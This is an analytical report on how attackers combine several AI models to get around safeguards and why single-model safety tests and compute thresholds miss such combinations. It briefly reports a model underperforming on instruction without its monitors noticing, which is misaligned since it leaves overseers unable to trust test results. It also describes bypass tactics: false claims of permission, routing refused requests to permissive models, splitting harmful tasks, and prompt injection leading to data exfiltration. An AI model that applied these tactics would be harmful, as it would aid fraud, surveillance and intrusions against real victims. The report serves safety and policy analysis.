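Evidence from outside the AI companies suggests that attackers often don't need to split tasks. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined prompt logs from attackers' own computers. It found that some attackers spread risky work over several sessions and files, but one of the most common methods was claiming to own the target. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) emphasizes splitting in its headline but also describes how well claims of ownership worked.

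The most elaborate example in the logs was Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures. No agent was given the whole objective. Its operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Cisco Talos found almost no sign that the models resisted. The operators also worded their instructions neutrally, so it is hard to tell how much splitting the task contributed to the lack of resistance.

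### How many attackers used several models?

Seven cases in these reports clearly involve several models, and four more probably do. Anthropic describes five of the seven, Cisco Talos describes one, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions the last, which involved a Chinese influence operator. The table shows what each model did and whether one permissive model (one that rarely refuses) could have replaced the combination.

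| Case | Source | What the models did | Would one permissive model have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform for virologists, found in May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude helped edit research documents, and other models took biology requests that Claude would refuse | Possibly |
| Fake dating profiles, April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude wrote the profiles' messages, and other models edited images and suggested replies for paid workers | Yes, if it could also edit images |
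| Surveillance platform in Mali | Anthropic | Claude helped build the platform, which ran on local models | Yes, if it could program well and run locally |
| Chinese software for targeting air defences | Anthropic | Claude helped build the software, which the actor connected to a private model | Unclear |
| Attacks on European political groups, spring 2026 | Anthropic | Claude helped with the attacks, and agents checked findings from different models | Probably, with less checking |
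| Chinese influence operation, reported in February 2026 | OpenAI | The operator used more than one model | Unclear |
| Attacks on Telegram apps | Cisco Talos | One model refused, and an uncensored model took over | Yes |

The platform for virologists most closely resembles the experiments. Anthropic discovered it after blocking a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful. The platform served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developer added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and then routed biology requests to more permissive models, while Claude continued to help edit the research documents.

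The platform therefore divided work according to what Claude would refuse, much as Jones and colleagues did. There is no evidence that the other models needed Claude's help, or that the models together gave working virologists anything they could not have got elsewhere. Anthropic does not claim that the researchers intended harm, and does not treat its biology cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

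In the Telegram case, the attacker switched models instead of splitting the task between them. The attacker, a Spanish speaker, spent a long time trying to get one model to look for weaknesses in apps that run inside Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model that was capable enough to do the work quickly. In at least one attack, the resulting agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users.

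The Chinese app studio behind the dating operation combined models because they had different abilities. It used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 real people over two weeks. Claude wrote the deceptive messages itself, because its instructions looked like ordinary role-play and nothing within a conversation revealed the fraud. The studio also hired people for video calls, which none of its models could make.

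In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a platform for the state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help but didn't stop the platform, which ran on local models. The work was divided much as in the experiments, with a capable model doing the engineering and other models doing the daily work. But the consultant didn't keep the harmful part away from Claude, as the software it helped write included a component that produced dossiers on people without requiring a warrant.

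The four probable cases are less detailed. In one, Claude wrote at least 1,500 image prompts for a Bangladeshi fake-news operation. Claude could not generate images, so Anthropic thinks the operator probably took the prompts to other models. Two more come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A probably Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video model, and a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to help with phishing. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) adds that the second group wanted to run its phishing automation on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Axios also reports the fourth case, an actor whom both OpenAI and Anthropic had caught. The actor therefore probably used both companies' models, but may not have used them for the same task.

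The true number of such cases is probably higher. Scripps News reported that many of the networks OpenAI described in October 2025 used ChatGPT alongside other models. Several influence operations in Anthropic's report used AI-generated faces, which must have come from another model.

Four other hacking groups are not counted here because it is unclear whether they split tasks between models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's account of research by CrowdStrike, a security company. Between May and August 2026, the groups used mostly Claude models and some DeepSeek models, and one group broke into at least 15 Argentine health care organisations. The use of both companies' models does not establish that any group combined them on one task. All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming that they had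 permission to test their targets.

The count also leaves out distillation. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of secretly collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models. It reports that one of them, Zhipu, used another American company's leading model to solve hacking challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu had first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because of its stronger safeguards. In its own research, Anthropic found that distillation doesn't pass on the original model's safeguards but can pass on dangerous abilities, even when the collected outputs contain little about dangerous subjects. But Anthropic doesn't link any attack in its report to a distilled model.

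### Models attached to ordinary tools

Combining systems made the clearest difference when attackers connected models to tools. The Chinese spying group relied mostly on freely available security programs, and its own software mainly connected them to Claude. Without those programs, Claude could have explained how to search a network but could not have searched one, and the same would have been true of a more permissive model.

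A Russian-speaking espionage group went further by giving its agents feedback. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, changed the malware until it went undetected, much as a coding agent revises code that fails its tests. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used a similar loop to look for unknown flaws in security products. Claude proposed flaws and wrote code to exploit them, and the group's system tested the code on lab copies of the products. These tests served as the checker, as in repeated sampling. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

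Attackers have also put calls to a model inside malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use such programs in active operations. According to Google, one of them, PROMPTSTEAL, queries a model hosted online for commands to collect information and copy documents. A programmer could have written these commands in advance, so the model probably added more flexibility than ability. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (February 2026) described malware that requests code from Google's Gemini while it runs.

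Other incidents show that models are becoming more useful to attackers, but not that attackers are combining them. In May 2026, Google reported finding attack code for a previously unknown flaw, the first such code it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. The attacker could have developed the code with a single capable model.

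### What can company reports establish?

AI companies can report only the misuse they detect, and splitting a task well makes detection less likely. Anthropic also chose its 2026 cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. The seven cases are therefore a minimum and don't show how often attackers combine models. Larger samples also include only attackers who were caught. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity, 67.3% of which used AI to make attack tools.

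Combinations of models are especially hard for one company to see. If an attacker gives Claude the harmless half of a task and runs an open model privately for the rest, Anthropic sees only the harmless half. The lack of a clear case is therefore weak evidence that nobody has used the method. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how the spying group used Claude. It thought the case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models, but its own data could not confirm this.

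Evidence from attackers' own computers avoids this problem because it can show every model they used, but it covers only attackers who left their files or servers exposed. It is still the best available evidence about why attackers might not bother to combine models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) notes that the hackers in the Cisco Talos study used mostly closed models, which run on their developers' servers and usually have safeguards. If a capable model will help someone who claims to have permission, the attacker has little reason to add a weaker one. That could change if developers make such claims less effective.

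The reports have also drawn criticism for what they leave out. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, an article in The Record, Martin (2026) writes that security experts largely applauded Anthropic's September 2026 report, but that it gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse. He notes that it includes in-depth analysis and technical indicators, such as addresses of attackers' servers, which he finds lacking in OpenAI's similar reports. Anthropic's report on the 2025 spying campaign had no such indicators and named no victims, so outsiders could check little of it. The 2026 report partly fixes this but still withholds many details, including the names of the institutions in its biology cases.

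Anthropic also has commercial interests in how readers interpret its findings, since it accuses competitors of copying its models and recommends AI for defence against the attacks it describes. This is a reason for caution about its estimates of how much Claude helped, though not for doubting that the incidents happened, particularly where other investigators found similar behaviour. Anthropic bases these estimates on the speed, scale and depth of an operation, without a comparison group. For example, the hacker who attacked European political groups got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. To show that combining models mattered, investigators would also need to know how many targets the same person could have got inside with only one of the models.

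## Why do tests of a single model miss what a combination can do?

AI companies can see only what their own models contributed to an attack. Their tests before release are similarly limited, because most measure what one model can do with tools its developer has chosen. A model can pass these tests and still make a harmful result possible when someone combines it with something the testers left out.

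### What does a pass establish?

The argument against relying on such tests has three premises:

1. A test fixes the tools a model can use, the partners it works with (other models or people) and the effort that testers put into getting good results.
2. What the model can help someone achieve depends on all three.
3. After release, people can choose different tools, partners and effort.

A pass therefore covers the tested setting and less favourable ones, but not more favourable ones. Let C(T, P, E) be the most that anyone can achieve using the model with tools T, partners P and effort E. Passing a test in the setting (T₀, P₀, E₀) shows that C(T₀, P₀, E₀) is below a danger level d. To conclude that C(T₁, P₁, E₁) is also below d, the tester needs a separate reason to think that the new setting adds less than the gap between C(T₀, P₀, E₀) and d.

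There is evidence that each of the three matters. Semgrep's models found far more software flaws when they saw only the relevant function, and Jones and colleagues found pairs of models that did much better together than apart. Even a simple instruction can help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. In a hacking test with 16 possible milestones, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 in a single attempt and 12.6 when the scaffold told it to keep trying if it stopped early. In Anthropic's biology tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward.

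*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) compares this problem to "feature interaction", a long-standing problem in software engineering in which two features work correctly alone but conflict when combined. This can happen with only one model. Tools for reading web pages and sending email are each useful alone, but an agent with both may follow instructions on a malicious page to email private data to a stranger.

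Spera proved that two sets of capabilities can each be safe but become unsafe when combined, which is why better components don't solve the problem. As Spera points out, neither component has to break any of its guarantees, so testing each one more carefully finds nothing to repair.

*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) adds that the same models can behave differently when rearranged. Changing the order in which they spoke could change the result dramatically, and early judgments spread whether or not they were right. The paper concludes that the arrangement is the main determinant of safety, which seems too strong, at least for misuse. In Jones and colleagues' coding experiment, changing the weak model while keeping the arrangement the same raised the success rate with Claude 3 Opus from 4% to 50%.

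### Is safety a property of models at all?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can even ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

The paper's main example is phishing. A phishing email may just tell someone about a deadline and ask them to open a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are also about ordinary bioengineering. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context separately.

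The exceptions are memorised copyrighted text and outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Narayanan and Kapoor first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They also think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks that hide instructions in a model's input.

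This argument is mostly about a model not knowing the user's purpose, so it applies even to a model working alone. The argument from combinations adds that a partner can supply missing abilities. Neither argument shows that a model's own properties are unimportant. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. Removing dual-use biology from training data is a good example of a model-level measure, since O'Brien and colleagues found that it withstood a great deal of fine-tuning, though not retrieval. This reply doesn't refute the more modest conclusion that a test result means little without a description of the setting.

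### Too many combinations to test

Developers could test combinations as well as single models, but the number of combinations grows quickly as models are added. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n models, so 100 models make 4,950 pairs, as well as 161,700 groups of three. If each pair took 20 working days to test, one team would need almost 400 years to test all the pairs, even without varying the tools or the order of the models.

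Most of these pairs don't need testing. Five highly capable models and ten permissive ones make only 50 pairs of the type Jones and colleagues studied. Software engineers also save work by testing many components together, since one test of a ten-part system covers 45 pairs. But that works best for faults that appear whenever the parts run together. A harmful combination may appear only if someone divides the task well, so a failed attempt is weak evidence of what a more skilled person could do. Jones and colleagues call their own results a lower bound for this reason. They expect that training the weak model to make better use of the strong one would raise the success rates.

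In Spera's framework, a combination is unsafe exactly when its joint capabilities include one of the smallest unsafe sets. With a complete list of those sets, evaluators could check new combinations without running them. For real models, however, nobody knows all the rules by which capabilities combine to produce others.

A program that correctly predicted whether any given agent is dangerous would also avoid the problem, but Franco and Gershenson prove that every such predictor is wrong about some agent. Their proof constructs an agent that runs the predictor on its own description, then requests a dangerous program if the prediction is "safe" and a harmless one if it is "unsafe". Like their argument from the halting problem, this proof does not rule out a predictor that works on ordinary agents.

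### A verdict can expire

The result of a safety test can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. In Jones and colleagues' coding experiment, Claude 3 Haiku helped Llama 2 13B succeed only 2.3% of the time, but helped Llama 2 70B succeed 39% of the time. If only the smaller Llama had existed when Haiku's developer tested it, even a test of the pair would have looked reassuring, and the larger Llama's release would have made that result obsolete. Jones and colleagues recommend testing a model for as long as it is in use, because any new release could create new risks.

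New releases can also reduce what an older model adds. Brown and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-5's help made no difference to Qwen3-235B. This does not reduce the total danger, because attackers can get the same answers from the newer model.

If a model is judged safe and that later stops being true, the problem is especially serious for open models, because a developer can't recall every copy of a model whose weights are public. If the weights are private, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw access.

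### How do tests try to allow for this?

Testers can't reproduce every setting, so they use elicitation to try to make the tested one as favourable to the model as possible. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that evaluations need to reach the upper limit of a model's abilities, using anything from carefully written prompts to outside tools. Developers may also test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

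A safety margin allows for improvements after the test. Suppose the danger level is a 50% success rate and the model reaches 30%. If testers expect better scaffolds to add 15 points, the model still passes, at 45%. This margin would cover gradual improvement, but not a jump as large as the one Llama 2 70B made when combined with Claude 3 Opus.

A third approach is to measure how much a system adds to what people already have. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this comparison and call the added risk "marginal risk". In 2024, they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk from non-consensual intimate images. Their judgment about software flaws needs revisiting because they made it before AI began finding them on a large scale.

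Uplift depends on which other models are already available. If V(M) is the most an attacker can achieve with a set of models M, then adding model m gives an uplift of

V(M ∪ {m}) − V(M)

In Jones and colleagues' coding experiment, adding Opus doesn't raise the success rate when no other model is available, but raises it by 39.4 percentage points when Llama 2 70B is already available. If Opus is available first, adding Llama raises the rate from zero to 42.7%. Whichever model is added second seems to cause most of the risk, though both are needed. An uplift test that compares people using a model with people using only the internet misses this combined effect, unless both groups can also use other models.

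Testing can also serve as an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor think red teams should build the most powerful attacks they can, so that defenders know what to prepare for, rather than try to certify that nobody can misuse a model. They think outside organisations should lead this work, since a developer has little incentive to discover misuse that it can't prevent.

### What does the EU's Code of Practice require?

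The most detailed public rules on elicitation are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, explains that the underlying legal duties took effect in August 2025 and that the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

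The Code, reproduced in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimizes the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. Testers must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the scaffolds and tools it is expected to be used with. They must consider systems the developer plans to build, and known systems built on similar models unless they can rule out a similar use. The Code also calls for enough computing power, access to versions with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which for most risks and test methods means at least 20 business days.

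The chapter applies to models rather than systems, but it says that assessments should consider the surrounding software and inference compute where these are reasonably foreseeable. It lists access to other AI models, and interactions with them, among the possible sources of risk, and it suggests studying the abilities of other models on the market. But it never explicitly requires a developer to run its model together with a competitor's. A developer whose risk scenarios include an attacker with several models would arguably have to do so, because its tests must match that attacker's skill. The duty is much less clear if the scenarios include no such attacker.

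The Code deals with expiry more directly. Developers must leave a safety margin for later improvements and for abilities that tests failed to bring out. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for calling a risk acceptable would no longer hold, and update their report to the EU's AI Office if one of those conditions occurs. Other grounds for an update include new tools, more inference compute, changes in how people build the model into systems, and any development that makes the assessment materially inaccurate. The release of another model that is dangerous in combination with the developer's own would seem to fall under the last of these, but the developer first has to recognise the danger.

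Developers must also update reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies when the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" have not changed. The Code counts access to other models as an affordance, so the exception might not apply if the model gains access to a new one, but the text is unclear on this.

A finding that one model is safe can also affect how another is assessed. The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is similar to a "safe reference model" and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. The comparison is sensible, but two models with the same average score may have different strengths, and so may behave differently in combinations.

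The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation rules with what eight developers reported doing. The practices it lists include flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per question in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both increase the effort put into testing a model, but neither combines the model with others.

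### Do developers test their models with other companies' models?

The contents list of Anthropic's September 2026 system card includes no test of Claude working with another company's model. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, mentions no such test for Astra. Both companies test thoroughly in other ways.

Anthropic says its risk assessment starts with what individual models can do. Its biology experts generally used a helpful-only version with web search and research tools, and it ran its hacking tests with safeguards off. It also tested teams of agents on a benchmark that required them to rebuild programs. A five-agent team reached a score of 0.6 twice as fast as a single agent, but all the agents were Claude models. Other companies' models appear mainly as comparisons. Anthropic ran some of those comparisons itself, so access isn't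 the main obstacle to testing its models together with theirs, although it can't get a competitor's private helpful-only version.

OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities depend on the setting, describing them as those it has "with the right tools and access". It also tests Astra against automated attackers that adapt over many turns. Those tests penalise harmful help and reward harmless responses. But when an attacker splits a task between models, a harmless response may be what the attacker needs, so a perfect score would not rule out the misuse that Jones and colleagues found.

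Anthropic's definition of a jailbreak comes closer to covering combinations of models, since it includes "multi-agent pipelines" as well as prompts and custom scaffolds. Under that definition, testers could use other companies' models as part of an attack. But they would still be trying to get past the safeguards, which someone who splits a task among models may not need to do.

### Can testing the strongest model cover every combination?

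A good reply to the argument from combinations is that evaluators can test the strongest model with its safeguards removed, excellent tools and plenty of computation. If that model is at least as good as every possible partner at every part of the task, replacing the partners with copies of it can't make the result worse. No combination could then do better than the strongest model does in this test, so evaluators wouldn't have to test 4,950 pairs.

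Testing a version of a model without refusals works well when the other model in the combination contributes only by not refusing. Such a version of Claude 3 Opus could probably have done the whole insecure-code task, which would have revealed the ability that the pair used. Jones and colleagues did not test one, but companies now routinely test such versions.

The reply fails when a partner is better at some part of the task. Suppose a task has two parts. Model A succeeds at the first part 90% of the time and the second 50%, while model B succeeds at the first 40% of the time and the second 80%. If the parts are independent, A completes the task 45% of the time and B 32%, but a system that uses A for the first part and B for the second succeeds 72% of the time. Giving A more attempts can close such a gap. With four independent attempts at each part and a reliable checker, A would succeed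 about 94% of the time. But more attempts don't help if A can't do one of the parts at all. Claude produces only text, for example, so no test of Claude alone can show what it could do with an image generator. The same problem arises with specialised scientific models. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could outperform specialised protein models on one task, but a scientist could use them together.

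The test can also underestimate the strongest model. Anthropic found that even its helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks, though it thinks this made little difference. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Better scaffolds and tools may appear after the test, so this kind of verdict can become outdated too.

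A more practical problem is that the test can clear a model only if the unrestricted version is not dangerous, and some leading models no longer meet that condition. OpenAI says that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for hacking, and Anthropic can't rule out that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Both companies therefore rely on safeguards to make release acceptable, so the risk depends on how much of the unrestricted model's ability an attacker can get from the version with safeguards.

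Fable 5.1 shows why a combination's abilities are hard to measure. When its safeguards flag a hacking request, most versions of the product pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards consistently flagged Anthropic's hacking tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on such tasks. That follows for requests the safeguards flag. But Fable 5.1 still answers ordinary programming requests itself, and Opus contributed ordinary programs in Jones and colleagues' experiment. To find out whether Fable 5.1 adds anything in that way, testers would have to give a permissive model access to the released version, then repeat the test with Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5.1.

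## Why is training compute a poor measure of a composite system?

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need the most thorough tests. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10^26. Training compute measures the computation used to make one model, so it doesn't change when someone connects that model to a search engine or a second model, or calls it a thousand times instead of once.

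### Why did regulators choose compute?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the use of training compute mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it is roughly 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data. For example, 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens give 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

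Large training runs are also hard to hide. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so 5,000 of them would need more than ten weeks to reach 10^25 operations. A cloud company can check the total without seeing the model's design. The computing for such a run cost about $7 million in 2024, so a high threshold mostly exempts universities and small companies.

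Most importantly, compute has tracked capability. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, relate a model's error in predicting text (its loss, L) to its size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains no matter how large the model is. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. More compute allows a larger N and D, which lowers the loss, and a model with a lower loss is usually more capable.

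Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They would use a compute threshold only to decide which models developers must report and test, and would base the required safeguards on the test results. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same view and adds that regulators need a way to update the threshold.

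A crude filter can work well if it errs by selecting harmless models, since later tests can clear them. But if it misses a dangerous system, there may be no later tests to catch it. The main question about composite systems is therefore how often the filter would miss them.

### How should regulators count ten models?

Suppose a developer uses a router to send each request to the most suitable of ten different models, each trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Every model is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but training all ten took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointed out that no policy explained whether to count each model's compute separately or add it up.

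In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest counting computation that directly changes the final model's weights. The compute used to train models that stay separate would therefore not be added together. If a developer merged the models, their compute would be added, with any shared base model counted once.

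They make an exception for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each input. For one built from existing models, they would count only the largest model's training compute. They acknowledge that a developer could then hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count all the compute a project used, except what went into pre-existing open resources. The table applies these rules to the ten models.

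| What the developer does | What counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes requests among the ten | Each model separately | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Builds them into a mixture of experts | The largest model | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Merges ten separately trained models | The sum | 3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Merges ten versions of one base model (2.5 × 10^24 for the base, 5 × 10^23 for each version) | The base once, plus each version | 7.5 × 10^24 | No |
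| Trains all ten for one project | The whole project | 3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Downloads ten existing open models | The project without open resources | 0 | No |

The first row and the last two rows could describe the same ten models and the same router. Their totals range from zero to three times the threshold, although the system can do the same things in each case.

Erben and colleagues argue against adding up the training compute of separate models because an ensemble typically has no capabilities beyond those of its members. That is reasonable for models that vote, since a vote often does worse than the best voter. It seems too strong for systems that divide a task. In the insecure-code experiment, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus did far better together than either did alone.

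Adding up the models' compute is no better justified, because the scaling formula has one model size (N), one dataset size (D) and no term for a second model. With ten times the compute, a developer would normally train a single model about three times as large on about three times as much data, and ten smaller models are not equivalent to that larger one. The sum counts the same knowledge ten times if all ten models are nearly identical. If they are very different specialists, counting only the largest ignores most of the system's knowledge.

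### How much training can inference replace?

Training compute also leaves out everything that happens after training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that computation spent in use can stand in for computation spent on training. He suggests a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

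Pre-training is the main and most expensive stage of training. The 0.7 figure is within the range of 0.5 to 1 from earlier research. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs about as well as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) similarly estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. Performance then tends to level off, except in mathematics and programming, where using 100,000 to a million times more inference compute may reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

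Pistillo and Villalobos put the normal inference compute of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at about 10^11 FLOP. They describe this as the compute for a request, but it is closer to the compute for one token, since a model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. A scaffold that has the model write 1,000 answers and keeps the best raises inference compute to 10^14 FLOP per token of the final answer. If the estimated trade-off between training and inference compute holds, the system performs like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, while its official training compute is still a tenth of the threshold. (Pistillo and Villalobos's version of this example raises inference from 10^11 to 10^15 FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude, not the three they state.) Under Ord's range, the same improvement could take from 100 to 10,000 times more inference.

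Whether this saves computation overall depends on how many answers someone needs. Inference compute per token normally grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so the 10^26 model would use about 10^12 FLOP per token, a hundredth of what the smaller system uses. The smaller system saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in training but uses an extra 9.9 × 10^13 for each token. The extra computation cancels the saving after a trillion tokens, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Someone who needs a few thousand good answers would therefore use less computation with the smaller system, while a company with a popular chatbot would soon use more.

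### What limits the exchange?

The two estimates agree partly because they share a source, a 2023 analysis that Villalobos wrote with a colleague. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings in training compute. Some of their data comes from *Large Language Monkeys*, which counted a programming problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The estimate therefore applies best where a program can check the answers.

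*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model. Extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training if the system can score answers well and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory also reproduces a common pattern in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of inference compute. If ten times the compute adds five percentage points, adding ten points takes a hundred times the compute.

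Ord thinks a model of GPT-4's generation might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute. But he expects such limits to rise as developers find better methods, and notes that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Since o3 was a different model with its own training, this doesn't show that a scaffold could help an older model make use of a similar increase.

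In 2024, Heim and Koessler were more doubtful, expecting improvements after pre-training to remain too small for a model to skip several generations. They still suggested that regulators could leave a margin of about a factor of ten, which would not cover a hundredfold saving. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened, partly because of extra computation during use.

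Research from 2026 has not settled on a better estimate of how inference compute trades off against training compute. Ansari repeats the trade between 10^26 and 10^24 without measuring it again. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats model size, training data and the number of samples as a joint choice, with separate budgets for training and inference. If a developer expects to sample many times, it can be better to "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more data than would otherwise be best. Each call then uses less compute, so the same inference budget allows more attempts. Two models with equal training compute may therefore differ greatly in how useful they are as parts of a composite system.

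A single exchange rate between training and inference compute is also harder to define now that many models reason at length before answering. A thousandfold increase in inference compute is very different when the baseline is an hour of reasoning rather than one short answer.

### Can developers get more from the same training compute?

Developers can also save compute during training by reusing models. In model expansion, they take a small trained model, add untrained parameters and continue training. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The 76% figure comes from an image model. The same method saved 39% and 60% on two small language models, so the top of the range may not apply to large language models.

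The table applies their estimates to a model at the EU's threshold. The figure for reuse covers distillation and two related methods.

| Technique | Saving in training compute | A 10^25 model could match one trained with |
|---|---|---|
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | 1.25 × 10^25 to 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Distillation and similar reuse | up to 10 times | up to 10^26 FLOP |
| 100 to 1,000 times more inference | about 100 times | about 10^27 FLOP |
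| 100,000 to a million times more inference, for mathematics and programming | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^28 to 10^29 FLOP |

The last row extrapolates from results for much smaller models and is the least certain. Expansion matters least because even its largest saving, about fourfold, is small compared with a threshold that regulators set in powers of ten.

Hooker argues more broadly that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. The language model Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the top scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also notes that neither the EU nor the US justified its choice of threshold.

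These comparisons show that a fixed amount of compute produces more capability each year. Compute may still be useful for comparing models from the same year, and Erben and colleagues recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Hooker proposes a threshold that moves with each year's models, together with an index that combines several measures. But a moving threshold doesn't address her objection about systems if it is still applied to one model at a time.

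### Would the filter still catch the dangerous systems?

Defenders of thresholds can reply that heavy inference is expensive and that cloud companies would notice it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains how these companies can add up how much computing a customer uses without knowing what it is for. The total is an upper limit on the size of any single job.

This works for mass use, but not for someone who needs only a few results. In the example above, 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 10^20 FLOP, about half of what one A100 chip can do in a week at full speed. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 100 million such answers. Chips run slower in practice, but a job of 1,000 answers would still look like ordinary use, and a person with a suitable chip wouldn't need a cloud company.

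Ord adds that developers can spread inference over several locations more easily than training. Identity checks on cloud customers may not help much either. According to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a vetoed Californian bill would have required these checks only for customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Checks on inference could apply at a much lower compute threshold, but Ansari notes that they would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many sent by software.

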